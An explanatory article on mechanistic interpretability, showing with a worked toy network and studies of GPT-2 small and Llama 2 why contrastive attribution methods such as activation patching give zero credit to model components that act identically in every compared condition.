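# What contrastive attribution misses: model components active in every condition

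## What do contrastive attribution methods compare?

Contrastive attribution is a way to explain a neural network's behaviour by comparing its internal activity in two or more conditions, such as two prompts, two collections of text, or two versions of the same model. Researchers record the activity in each condition, look for parts of the network that differ, or whose effects on the output differ, and attribute the behaviour to those parts. The approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms people can understand. The comparison misses any part that does exactly the same thing in every condition, however much the behaviour depends on it.

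### The parts of a transformer

The language models in this research are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents as a running sum. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running total at each token's position the residual stream.

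Attention heads and neurons are the two kinds of parts that add to the stream. An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and uses those weights to carry information from them into the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small, an old and heavily studied model, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Neurons are grouped into a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, with one block per layer. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, called its activation, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

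After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because each part of the model adds its output to the stream, the logit for "Rome" is a sum of contributions from individual heads and neurons, though a rescaling step near the end complicates the calculation slightly. The sum includes the contributions of parts that add the same amount whatever the prompt.

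Here, a component is any part that a researcher can score or change on its own. The most common examples are attention heads and neurons. Others include the channels of an image network, the experts in models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent activations as a combination of many units, only a few of which are active at once.

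### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest contrastive method, the difference of means, subtracts a component's average activation in one condition from its average in another. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) applies it to pairs of multiple-choice prompts. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The two copies of this prompt are identical except that one ends with the letter for yes and the other with the letter for no. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, subtracted one recording from the other, and averaged the differences over all the pairs for a given behaviour.

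The result is a steering vector, which they added back into the stream while the model answered new questions. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector barely changed the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

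Panickssery and colleagues hold the rest of the prompt constant to cancel other variables that might confuse the result. The method was still in use in 2026, when *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reviewed several ways of building steering vectors and adopted the difference of means as the simpler and well-supported choice.

Other researchers apply the same subtraction to individual neurons to choose which ones to study. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) compares original and AI-written texts. It scores each neuron by the difference between its mean activations on the two kinds of text, divided by a pooled standard deviation, and analyzes in detail the 500 neurons with the largest scores in either direction. The paper also records how often each neuron fires, but does not use that figure in the ranking.

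Contrastive methods can compare more than two conditions. The method in *Language Arithmetics* (2025) counts how often each neuron fires on text in each of several languages and turns the counts into a distribution over languages. It then keeps the 1 to 5 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, meaning those that fire mostly for one or two languages. A neuron that fires equally often in every language has the highest possible entropy, so the method excludes it.

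### Patching the Colosseum

A difference in a component's activity between two prompts may not affect the output. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, in which they copy the component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on the other and measure the effect on the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with an example of factual recall, asking how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations on that prompt carry many pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. A researcher may care only about the landmark.

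1. Choose a second prompt that changes the landmark and little else, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose the activations to test, for example the output of the MLP in each layer.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those outputs.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but at one layer overwrite the MLP's output with the saved one.
5. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the ordinary Colosseum run.
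6. Repeat for every other layer.

The patched output usually falls between the two unpatched outputs. If the swap at some layer makes "Paris" more likely and "Rome" less likely, the MLP at that layer carried information about which landmark the sentence mentions. If the swap changes nothing, that information was probably elsewhere, or other components compensated for the change.

Lincroft and colleagues give an example of this in a real model, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the Louvre. They took the whole layer 20 residual stream at the word "Tower" and moved it into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

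The prompt that produces the behaviour is usually called the clean prompt, and the altered one the corrupted prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patch from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how much of the clean behaviour returns, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is full recovery. Patching from corrupted into clean instead tests which patches disrupt the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can pick out different components, because restoring one component may not bring the behaviour back while another that it depends on is still corrupted.

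The choice of second prompt determines which components the experiment can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda offer two alternatives to the Louvre prompt. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model stores the language of the prompt, but may miss the components that recall the fact. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the components that select which attribute of the landmark to recall.

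The measurement often adds a further contrast. Researchers commonly score a patch by the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. If the two answers are "Rome" and "Paris", a component that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change the score. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an advantage because it lets researchers control for things they don't want to measure.

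### Estimates, and comparisons of two models

Patching every component separately means running the model again for each one, and a large model may have billions of components (*AtP*, 2024). Attribution patching estimates the effects of these patches with less computation. It multiplies the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts by the gradient, which is how fast the output measure would change if the activation changed slightly. The product approximates the effect of a real patch. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the network at once, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains.

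The estimate treats a curved function as a straight line, so it can be wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the quadratic term the straight line leaves out, and proposes a correction for it. But the correction only brings the estimate closer to the result of an actual patch between the same two prompts.

The conditions can also be two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow subject with their originals. The researchers ran the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, averaged the differences, and translated the result into words. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the top words included "Culinary", although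 the text had nothing to do with baking. An AI agent with access to these differences did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original model on the same text cancels out whatever fine-tuning left unchanged. This comparison can clearly reveal a behavior that the fine-tuned model shows on every prompt, whereas comparing two prompts within that model would cancel it out.

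### Merkel, Biden and the country

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of what a patching experiment misses. The clean prompt is "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which the model completes with "Germany". The other prompt is "Joe Biden is the leader of", with the answer "America". Patching between them will find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It won't find components that are unaffected by the change. Heimersheim and Nanda name two groups of these, those that make the answer a country and those that detect that the sentence is about a political leader.

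As a hypothetical example, suppose a neuron makes the model more likely to name any country whenever a sentence has this form. The neuron has the same activation on both prompts, so copying its value from the Biden run into the Merkel run doesn't change the output. Yet it may contribute substantially to the model's answer. Merkel also led a party, and without something to favour countries, the model might well have named the party instead.

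Heimersheim and Nanda present the example as a point in favour of patching, because patching can trace one difference precisely while controlling for the rest. This is surely an advantage for someone studying how the model tells the two leaders apart, but the experiment explains only part of how the model arrives at "Germany".

### Shared is not the same as constant

Contrastive methods don't necessarily miss a component just because it is active in both conditions. A shared component is one that is active in every compared condition, and a constant component is a shared component whose activation has the same value in all of them. The neuron that favours countries is constant, but many shared components have activations that vary between conditions.

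The best-known counterexample comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Three of the attention heads responsible, called name mover heads, attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated each one attending fully to a name and checked whether that name was among the top five predictions. It was in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

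Now change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the answer becomes "John". Zhang and Nanda used exactly this swap, and found that the name mover heads go on attending as before, with the two names' roles exchanged. The heads are active on both prompts and do the same job on both. But on one prompt they write "Mary" into the stream and on the other they write "John". Patch such a head from one run into the other and it brings the wrong name with it, so the experiment has something to detect. (Detection still isn't guaranteed. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time after this swap and scored them by logit difference, only one of the three name movers passed their threshold.)

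Whether a method can detect a shared component whose output varies depends on what the method compares. Patching works on one pair of prompts at a time, so it keeps the difference between "Mary" and "John". A difference of means may lose it, because over many pairs with randomly drawn names, a name mover head writes each name about equally often in both conditions, and its two averages are nearly the same. The language-neuron method counts only how often a neuron fires, so a neuron that fires equally often in every language scores as unspecific even if its activation is much stronger in some of them.

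A single component can also be constant in one respect and variable in another. Wang and colleagues make this point about ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the particular input. For that value, they used the component's average activation over a chosen set of other sentences, called the reference distribution. Averaging removes what varies across those sentences, such as which name a head outputs, and preserves what they share, such as the fact that the head outputs a name.

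The choice of sentences therefore matters. In every sentence of the original task one name appears twice, so an average over those sentences would have kept the information that a name is duplicated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. A component that is constant across one set of conditions may vary across another.

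Contrastive attribution methods credit components for differences between conditions. Can these methods miss components that are active in every condition, and how much of a behaviour can those components account for? If they can account for a lot, how could a researcher find them?

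## What score does a component get when it is the same in both conditions?

A constant component scores exactly zero under every formula that subtracts or swaps its activations between two conditions. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why.

Suppose a network has three components, s, g and b, and combines them into one output:

y = g·s + b

The value of s is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, while g is 2 and b is 3 on both. The output is therefore 2·1 + 3 = 5 on the clean prompt and 2·0 + 3 = 3 on the corrupted one.

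If y is the logit of the right answer, s might carry the identity of the landmark in the Colosseum example. The component g is a gate that controls how strongly that signal reaches the output, much as an attention weight does. The component b adds a fixed amount, like the imagined neuron that favours countries.

The clean output depends on all three components. Setting b to zero lowers y from 5 to 2, a loss of 3. Setting either g or s to zero lowers y to 3, a loss of 2, so by this test b is the most important component in the network. (The three losses add up to 7, more than the original 5, because zeroing g and zeroing s remove the same product.)

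### Four formulas

In what follows, a is a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ is its activation on the corrupted prompt. The difference of means is

mean(a) − mean(a′)

where each average runs over all the prompts in a condition. With one prompt in each, s scores 1 and the other two score 0.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) applies a subtraction of this kind to neurons, to find the ones behind a failure that a chat format triggers. The score is a neuron's activation in the failing state minus its activation in the working state, and the paper keeps the eight neurons with the highest scores. It also monitors a second group of neurons, which it interprets as doing the reasoning itself. These fire strongly in both states, so a large difference between the states would not identify them, and the paper selects them separately by their high activity in both.

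Activation patching measures an effect on the output instead. *AtP* defines the effect on one pair of prompts as

y(clean run with a replaced by a′) − y(clean run)

For s this is 3 − 5 = −2. For g, the patch overwrites a 2 with a 2, so nothing later in the network changes and the effect is 0. The same goes for b. Patching in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, gives +2 for s and 0 for g and b. Patching several components at once doesn't help either, since patching g and s together has the same effect as patching s alone.

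Attribution patching estimates that effect as

(a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

where the second factor is the gradient on the clean run. The gradients are 2 for s, 1 for g and 1 for b. A small increase in any of the three would raise the output, so the gradient alone does register g and b. But the formula multiplies it by the difference in activation, which leaves (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 for s, (2 − 2) × 1 = 0 for g, and (3 − 3) × 1 = 0 for b. In a real model a is often a vector and the product a dot product, which is still zero if no entry of the vector changes.

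Integrated gradients refine the second factor. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted the technique to the connections between components, because a gradient can be near zero at the clean prompt even when a larger change in the activation would matter a great deal. They average the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

(a′ − a) × average of ∂y/∂a between the two prompts

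Hanna and colleagues use five blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead blends a component's own two activations, in ten steps. In the small network, s scores −2 with either method because its gradient is 2 everywhere. The average gradient is between 0 and 1 for g and is 1 for b, but the formula multiplies both by zero, so both components score zero.

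| Component | Clean value | Corrupted value | Difference of means | Patching | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Loss when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| g | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A better gradient can't change the last two rows. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the layers while conserving the total. On a standard task, its estimates were closer to the results of real patching than those of attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both this method and the one from Hanna and colleagues, and notes that they differ only in the second factor of the product. The first factor is still the difference in activation, so both methods give a score of zero to a component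 that is the same in both conditions.

The three patching scores in the s row have a magnitude of 2, which is the gap between the two outputs. The scores divide up only this gap, so they leave out the other 3 units of the clean output, which the corrupted output also has.

### Words and pixels that match the baseline

The same thing happens to methods that score a model's inputs instead of its internal components. Hanna and colleagues point out that attribution patching is essentially the same as an older input method. That method subtracts the embedding at the same position in a reference input, called the baseline, from a token's embedding and multiplies the difference by the gradient. Integrated gradients also began as an input method of this form.

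One test sentence is "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with a plural verb such as "are". The matched sentence has "key" instead of "keys". If that sentence is the baseline, "keys" gets all the attribution, and the other four words get zero because their embeddings are the same in both sentences. Yet without some of those words, the model presumably wouldn't predict a verb at all.

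A different baseline gives zero scores to different inputs. For images, a common baseline is all black. Every black pixel in the input image then matches the baseline and scores zero, even if the model is classifying a black letter on a white page.

The choice of reference matters in the same way inside the network. Marks and colleagues have a version of their formulas for data that doesn't come in pairs, in which they put zero in place of a′. For attribution patching on the clean prompt of the small network, this gives (0 − 3) × 1 = −3 for b, and −2 each for g and s, which matches the losses in the last column of the table. So the product of a difference and a gradient can detect a constant component perfectly well, provided that the difference isn't between two prompts on which the component does the same thing. (Zero has problems of its own as a reference, since a component may never take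 that value in normal use.)

### What the gate does, the signal gets credit for

A component that adds the same amount to the output in both conditions gets a score of 0. A constant gate also gets 0, but it scales the score of the component it multiplies. Patching s has an effect of −2 only because g is 2. If g were 10 on both prompts, patching s would have an effect of −10, and patching g would still have an effect of 0. A reader would conclude from the scores that s had become five times as important, although s had not changed.

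Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a real circuit with this structure. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves few enough connections to trace by hand. One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. An early layer computes two things from the opening quote:

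- a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of quote;
- a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies the classifier's value from there to the last token. The head's search also uses its query at the last token, which is a constant positive number.

Suppose a researcher patches between a prompt with a double quote and the same prompt with a single quote. The classifier flips sign, so patching will find it. The detector is positive in both prompts, and if its value is the same, patching it does nothing. The same is true of the query, although the head couldn't locate the quote without both of them. Gao and colleagues found the detector because they replaced each candidate for removal with its average over the whole training distribution, rather than with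 its value on the other prompt. Most tokens in Python code are not opening quotes, so the detector's average differs from its value on an opening quote.

A gate on a signal resembles a logical AND, since the signal gets through only if both are on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) argues that patching corrupted activations into a clean run recovers every input of an AND, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run recovers every input of an OR. One might therefore expect the first direction to find g.

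Patching would detect both s and g if the corrupted prompt set both to 0, because copying either zero into the clean run would lower y from 5 to 3. But patching detects an input only if its corrupted value differs from its clean one. When g is 2 on both prompts, patching g has no effect in either direction, while patching s still changes y in both.

Chen and colleagues propose running both directions and comparing the results. They count an input found only in the first direction as part of an AND, and they expect a component that simply adds to the output to be found in both. Here s is found in both, so the comparison would give the wrong logic as well as an incomplete list.

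### Why the usual check passes

After choosing a circuit, researchers normally test its faithfulness, and one might expect this test to expose a missing component. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, the model runs on the clean prompt, but every connection outside the circuit carries its activation from the corrupted run. *Failure by Interference* (2025) does the same for whole components, in circuits that close parentheses. Hanna and colleagues then put the result on a scale:

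faithfulness = (circuit output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

To test the circuit that contains only s, we keep s at 1 and set g and b to their corrupted values, 2 and 3. The output is 5, so the faithfulness is (5 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 100 percent. Replacing g and b changes nothing because their values are the same in both conditions. They still contribute to the output, and their contribution is counted as the circuit's.

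Setting everything outside the circuit to zero gives an output of 1·0 + 0 = 0. The fully zeroed network also outputs 0 and the intact network outputs 5, so on a scale from zeroed to intact, the same circuit scores 0 percent.

| Components in the circuit | Faithfulness when the rest takes corrupted values | Faithfulness when the rest is zero |
|---|---|---|
| s | 100% | 0% |
| b | 0% | 60% |
| s and g | 100% | 40% |
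| s, g and b | 100% | 100% |

The two tests rank the first two rows in opposite order. The circuit that contains only b is useless under one test but reproduces more than half of the output under the other.

Replacing components with their averages doesn't help if the averages come from the same prompts. Marks and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with its average over the dataset. In the small network, the average of s over the two prompts is 0.5, while g and b keep their values, so the empty circuit outputs 4. The circuit with only s outputs 5, which is again 100 percent of the distance from the empty circuit to the full network. Marks and colleagues describe the empty circuit's performance as that of the model when it has information about the task but not about the particular input.

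They also run the opposite test, which removes the circuit and checks that performance collapses. The circuit with only s passes this test too, because replacing s with its average while leaving g and b unchanged drops the output to the floor of 4. So a circuit that omits two of the network's three components gets a perfect score on both tests.

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that use 1 to 2 percent of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and keep at least 85 percent of its performance, measured as a share of the performance gap between the clean and the corrupted prompt. The other connections still carry activations from running the model on the corrupted prompt, which is nearly identical to the clean one, so the result gives no reason to think that the circuit could do the task without them.

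*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports the same dependence on the replacement value in a transformer whose algorithm was known, because a compiler had produced its weights from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, only to get token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit can therefore leave out this connection if researchers replace its activation with one from another input, which contains the same positions, but needs it if they replace the activation with zeros, which removes the positions.

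Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit. Three automatic search methods, all of which swap activations between inputs or approximate such a swap, then failed to recover that circuit in full. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to include only what the model needs when activations come from another input, and all three methods recovered it perfectly. The searches had worked as designed but had been scored against a circuit defined by a different test. Miller and colleagues don't say which circuit is right. In their view, a researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task, and the choice of replacement value determines the answer even if the researcher hasn't thought about it.

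A test can be strict in other ways and still have this gap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that many evaluations overstate a circuit's accuracy because they keep all the outgoing connections of a chosen component instead of only those the search selected. In its experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Keeping only the selected connections corrects that error, but it wouldn't expose the absence of g or b as long as the connections outside the circuit carry values from a matched prompt.

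### Misses by construction and misses by threshold

Several other kinds of shared component can get a low score, and some are much easier to recover than g and b.

| Case | Example | Difference of means | Patching and its estimates | Reason for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | b is 3 on both prompts | Zero | Zero | Construction |
| Constant gate on a varying signal | g is 2 on both prompts | Zero | Zero; the signal gets the credit | Construction |
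| Same average, different values within pairs | s goes from 1 to 0 in half the pairs and from 0 to 1 in the rest | Zero | Not zero on any pair | Construction for the difference of means; for patching, only the averaging of positive and negative effects |
| Same activity, different content | A name mover head writes "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on the other | Zero if the names balance out over many prompts | Usually not zero | Balanced averages for the difference of means; thresholds for patching |
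| Equal support for both answers | A component raises the logits of both names by the same amount | Not zero if its average activation differs | Zero under the logit difference | Construction of the output measure |
| Small change | g is 2 on one prompt and 1.9 on the other | Small | Small | Thresholds and top-k selection |

Suppose s averages 0.5 over all the clean prompts and 0.5 over all the corrupted ones, so the difference of means is zero. Patching moves y by −2 in half the pairs and by +2 in the others. A researcher who looks at single pairs will see these effects, but averaging the signed effects gives zero again. *AtP* therefore takes the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, which gives 2.

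When a component's activity is the same in both conditions but its content differs, as with the name mover heads, whether patching misses it depends on the researcher's threshold. Zhang and Nanda set theirs at two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads, and two of the three name movers did not reach it. A lower threshold would have included more heads but also more false positives.

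Equal support for both answers is a separate problem, caused by the output measure. Suppose the network produces two logits, g·s + b for the right name and b for the wrong one. The logit difference is g·s, so even setting b to zero doesn't change it. In the formula for attribution patching, the gradient is then zero, whatever the difference in activation. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the log-probability of the right answer does respond to components that boost both names, so a researcher looking for them can use that measure instead. This helps only if the component's activation differs between the prompts. If b is 3 on both, patching doesn't change the output, so no output measure can detect the component.

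The last row is the mildest case. If g falls from 2 on the clean prompt to 1.9 on the corrupted one, patching it lowers y from 5 to 4.9. Its score of −0.1 is small beside the −2 for s, so a search that keeps only the strongest components will drop g, though one that keeps more would include it. Marks and colleagues once set their threshold high on purpose, to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, and the resulting 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Much of what such a circuit leaves out depends on how many components the researchers are willing to study.

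A component with a score of exactly zero falls below any positive threshold, and the usual safeguards against estimation errors don't change that. *AtP* identifies two ways in which attribution patching can underestimate a component's effect. The component may feed into an attention weight that is already close to 0 or 1, where the gradient is nearly flat. Or its direct effect on the output may almost cancel its effect through later layers, so that a small error in either is large relative to the total. In both cases a real patch has a larger effect than estimated, and the paper corrects the estimate.

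The paper also offers a diagnostic for effects that the corrected estimates still miss. It patches random subsets of the remaining components and uses the results to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. But these are again effects of swapping activations between two prompts, and for b that effect is zero. The diagnostic could therefore find no missed effect in the small network even though b supplies 3 of the 5 units of output.

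## Have circuit studies of language models left shared components out?

A well-known circuit study of GPT-2 small left out several attention heads that contribute to almost every prediction on its task. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found these heads with a method that needs only one prompt. They did not ablate the heads, so it is unclear how much the model depends on them.

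### The circuit for indirect objects

The task with Mary and John is called indirect object identification, where the indirect object is the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference between the two logits is 3.56.

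To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, which replaces a component's activation only on its way to chosen later components. They looked first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. The replacement activations came from the sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". These have the same grammar but no single right answer.

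The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Its main part works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads send a similar signal with the help of previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the one after it.
2. At the last token, another group of heads picks up the signal and steers the name mover heads away from "John".
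3. The name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Wang and colleagues then replaced all the other heads with their averages over three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87 percent of the logit difference.

### What keeps running outside the circuit

That 87 percent depends on the other 118 heads as well as the 26, because the 118 still output their averages. Wang and colleagues took a separate average for each template so that every word position kept its grammatical role. Suppose one of the excluded heads makes the model predict a person's name after "gave a drink to". It would do so in the three-name sentences too, so its average output would be nearly the same as its original output.

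Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the outputs of excluded heads with zero, which gave noisy results. They suggest that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as an implicit bias term. Component b in the small network was such a term.

All 12 MLPs also keep running, but this is because the study considered only attention heads as candidates for the circuit. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the first MLP's output with its average over three-name sentences. This reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model favoured "John". Replacing a constant output with its average would have changed nothing. The first MLP presumably carries information about which names appear where, and the comparison with three-name sentences could detect that, so the circuit omits this MLP because of the study's scope rather than the contrast.

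The study checked for missing components by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the two. For some sets the gap reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, so the circuit is certainly incomplete. But this check also substitutes averages over three-name sentences, so it can't detect a missing head whose output is the same in both kinds of sentence.

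### Tracing a prediction from a single prompt

Ferrando and Voita avoid the second prompt by working backwards through the sums that make up the residual stream:

1. Run the model once and save every vector that its components add to the stream.
2. Start with the final state of the stream at the last token, from which the model computes its prediction.
3. List the vectors that add up to this state. One is the earlier state of the stream. The others are the output of an MLP or, in an attention layer, one vector for each head and each token that the head reads from.
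4. Score each vector by how close it is to the sum.
5. Keep the vectors that score above a threshold, and repeat the procedure from the states they came from until nothing is left to trace.

For a vector z in a sum y, the score is

closeness(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z, y) = closeness(z, y) / total closeness of all the vectors in the sum

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector that is further from the sum than zero is gets no credit.

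When applied to the clean prompt of the small network, this formula detects b. The output of 5 is the sum of g·s, which is 2, and b, which is 3. Their closeness scores are 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 − 2 = 3, so their importances are 0.4 and 0.6. The formula doesn't use b's value on any other prompt. However, it gives no separate score to the gate g. Ferrando and Voita treat each attention weight as a fixed number and score the vector after multiplying by it, so whatever sets the weight gets no score for setting it.

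### Heads in nearly every route

Ferrando and Voita ran this procedure on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small with a threshold of 0.03, and counted how often each head kept at least one vector. Most of the heads that appeared often were in the circuit Wang and colleagues had found. But several heads outside that circuit appeared in nearly every route.

Ferrando and Voita then traced the three-name sentences in the same way and subtracted one set of frequencies from the other. The extra heads disappeared from the result. They conclude that a route contains both generic and task-specific components, whereas patching finds only components needed for the task but not for the contrasting prompt.

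Their result for previous token heads complicates this conclusion. These heads were important for both kinds of sentence, so subtracting the frequencies removed them too. Yet patching had found two of them, and Wang and colleagues include both in the circuit. Patching probably detected them because, like the name movers, they carry information about different names on the two prompts. A count of activity misses this difference because the heads are active on both.

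The extra heads therefore need not be constant, even though they vanish when one frequency is subtracted from the other. Their absence from the patching circuit is better evidence that they are constant, but it has several possible explanations. Their outputs may be the same on both prompts or differ only in ways that don't affect the logit difference, or their effects may have been too small for the researchers to include them.

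Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, found a similar pattern in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They traced 50 examples each of the indirect object task in English and Chinese, and used an English past-tense task as a control. Head frequencies correlated at 0.72 between the two indirect object tasks, and at 0.48 between the English one and the control. Many of the heads frequent in both English tasks were also frequent in the Chinese one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these heads may be important in a wide range of tasks, but say that this needs further testing. They also used path patching, and note that information flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components.

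### Years ending in 01 and 00

Ferrando and Voita's second comparison uses a task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 small does this well. On average, the total probability it assigns to valid endings is 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for invalid ones.

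For their second prompt, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, so patching in its output makes the model assign higher probability to years that are too early. Using this contrast, they found a circuit of seven attention heads and four MLPs. The heads carry the start year to the last token, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. When the rest of the model ran on the 01 sentence, the gap in probability fell only from 81.7 to 72.7 points.

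The 01 sentence has the same noun, century and form. If some component makes the model produce a two-digit number at all, it presumably does so on both prompts, so this experiment wouldn't find it.

Ferrando and Voita traced both the original and the contrasting sentences. When the contrast used 01, the same heads mattered for both, so subtraction left little. The heads from the greater-than circuit stood out with 00 because they became less important on the contrasting sentences. Ferrando and Voita attribute this difference to what the prompts require, since after 01 the model still has to rule out endings such as 00. They argue that the discrepancy contradicts the original study and shows that patching is fragile.

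The two results probably do not contradict each other, because Ferrando and Voita compared how often heads were active, whereas Hanna and colleagues measured what happened when a head carried "01" instead of "32".

Tokenization may be a simpler explanation for the 00 result. GPT-2's tokenizer normally turns a year such as 1700 into a single token, but splits 1732 into "17" and "32". Hanna and colleagues excluded single-token years for this reason. If the 00 sentences were tokenized normally, they had no separate token for the last two digits, which the greater-than heads attend to. Ferrando and Voita don't mention this when they discuss the result. The two prompts also have nearly the same correct answers, since 98 of the 100 two-digit endings are later than 01 and 99 are later than 00. Tokenization therefore seems at least as likely an explanation for the change in the heads.

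Comparing a different pair of prompts could miss the whole circuit. Hanna and colleagues also tried "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be below 32. GPT-2 small wrongly predicts numbers above 32, using the same circuit as on the original prompt. If a researcher compared the two prompts to find what makes the model favour later years, the same components would be doing much the same thing on both.

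*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 changes with the choice of prompts. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of two prompt pairs. One pair begins "The senators like" and "The senator likes", and the other is "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". On the teachers prompt, the full model had a probability difference of 0.12 and the pair's own circuit had 0.07. The circuit from the senators pair gave −0.22, which reverses the model's preference. A circuit that is accurate for the contrast that produced it can therefore be wrong for another example of the same task.

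### Heads that Llama 2 uses everywhere

Because information flow routes don't need matched prompts, Ferrando and Voita could also apply them to ordinary text. They ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from a web corpus and looked for heads that were important in general. They defined a previous token head as one that gets more than half its influence from the preceding token in at least 70 percent of cases. The model has several of these, and almost all were by far the most important heads in their layers.

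They also found early-layer heads that combine the pieces of a word that the tokenizer splits. These heads were important only at the later pieces of a word, so they are general without being active on every token. Comparing two texts might miss them if both contained split words, but comparing first pieces with later ones would find them easily.

Other heads were specialized. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text. The heads for code and for languages other than English were different from both of these groups. Addition and subtraction used largely the same heads, though a few were active for only one of them. A study that compared how often each head was active in addition and in subtraction would find those few but miss most of the heads the model uses for arithmetic.

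### Does a frequent head matter?

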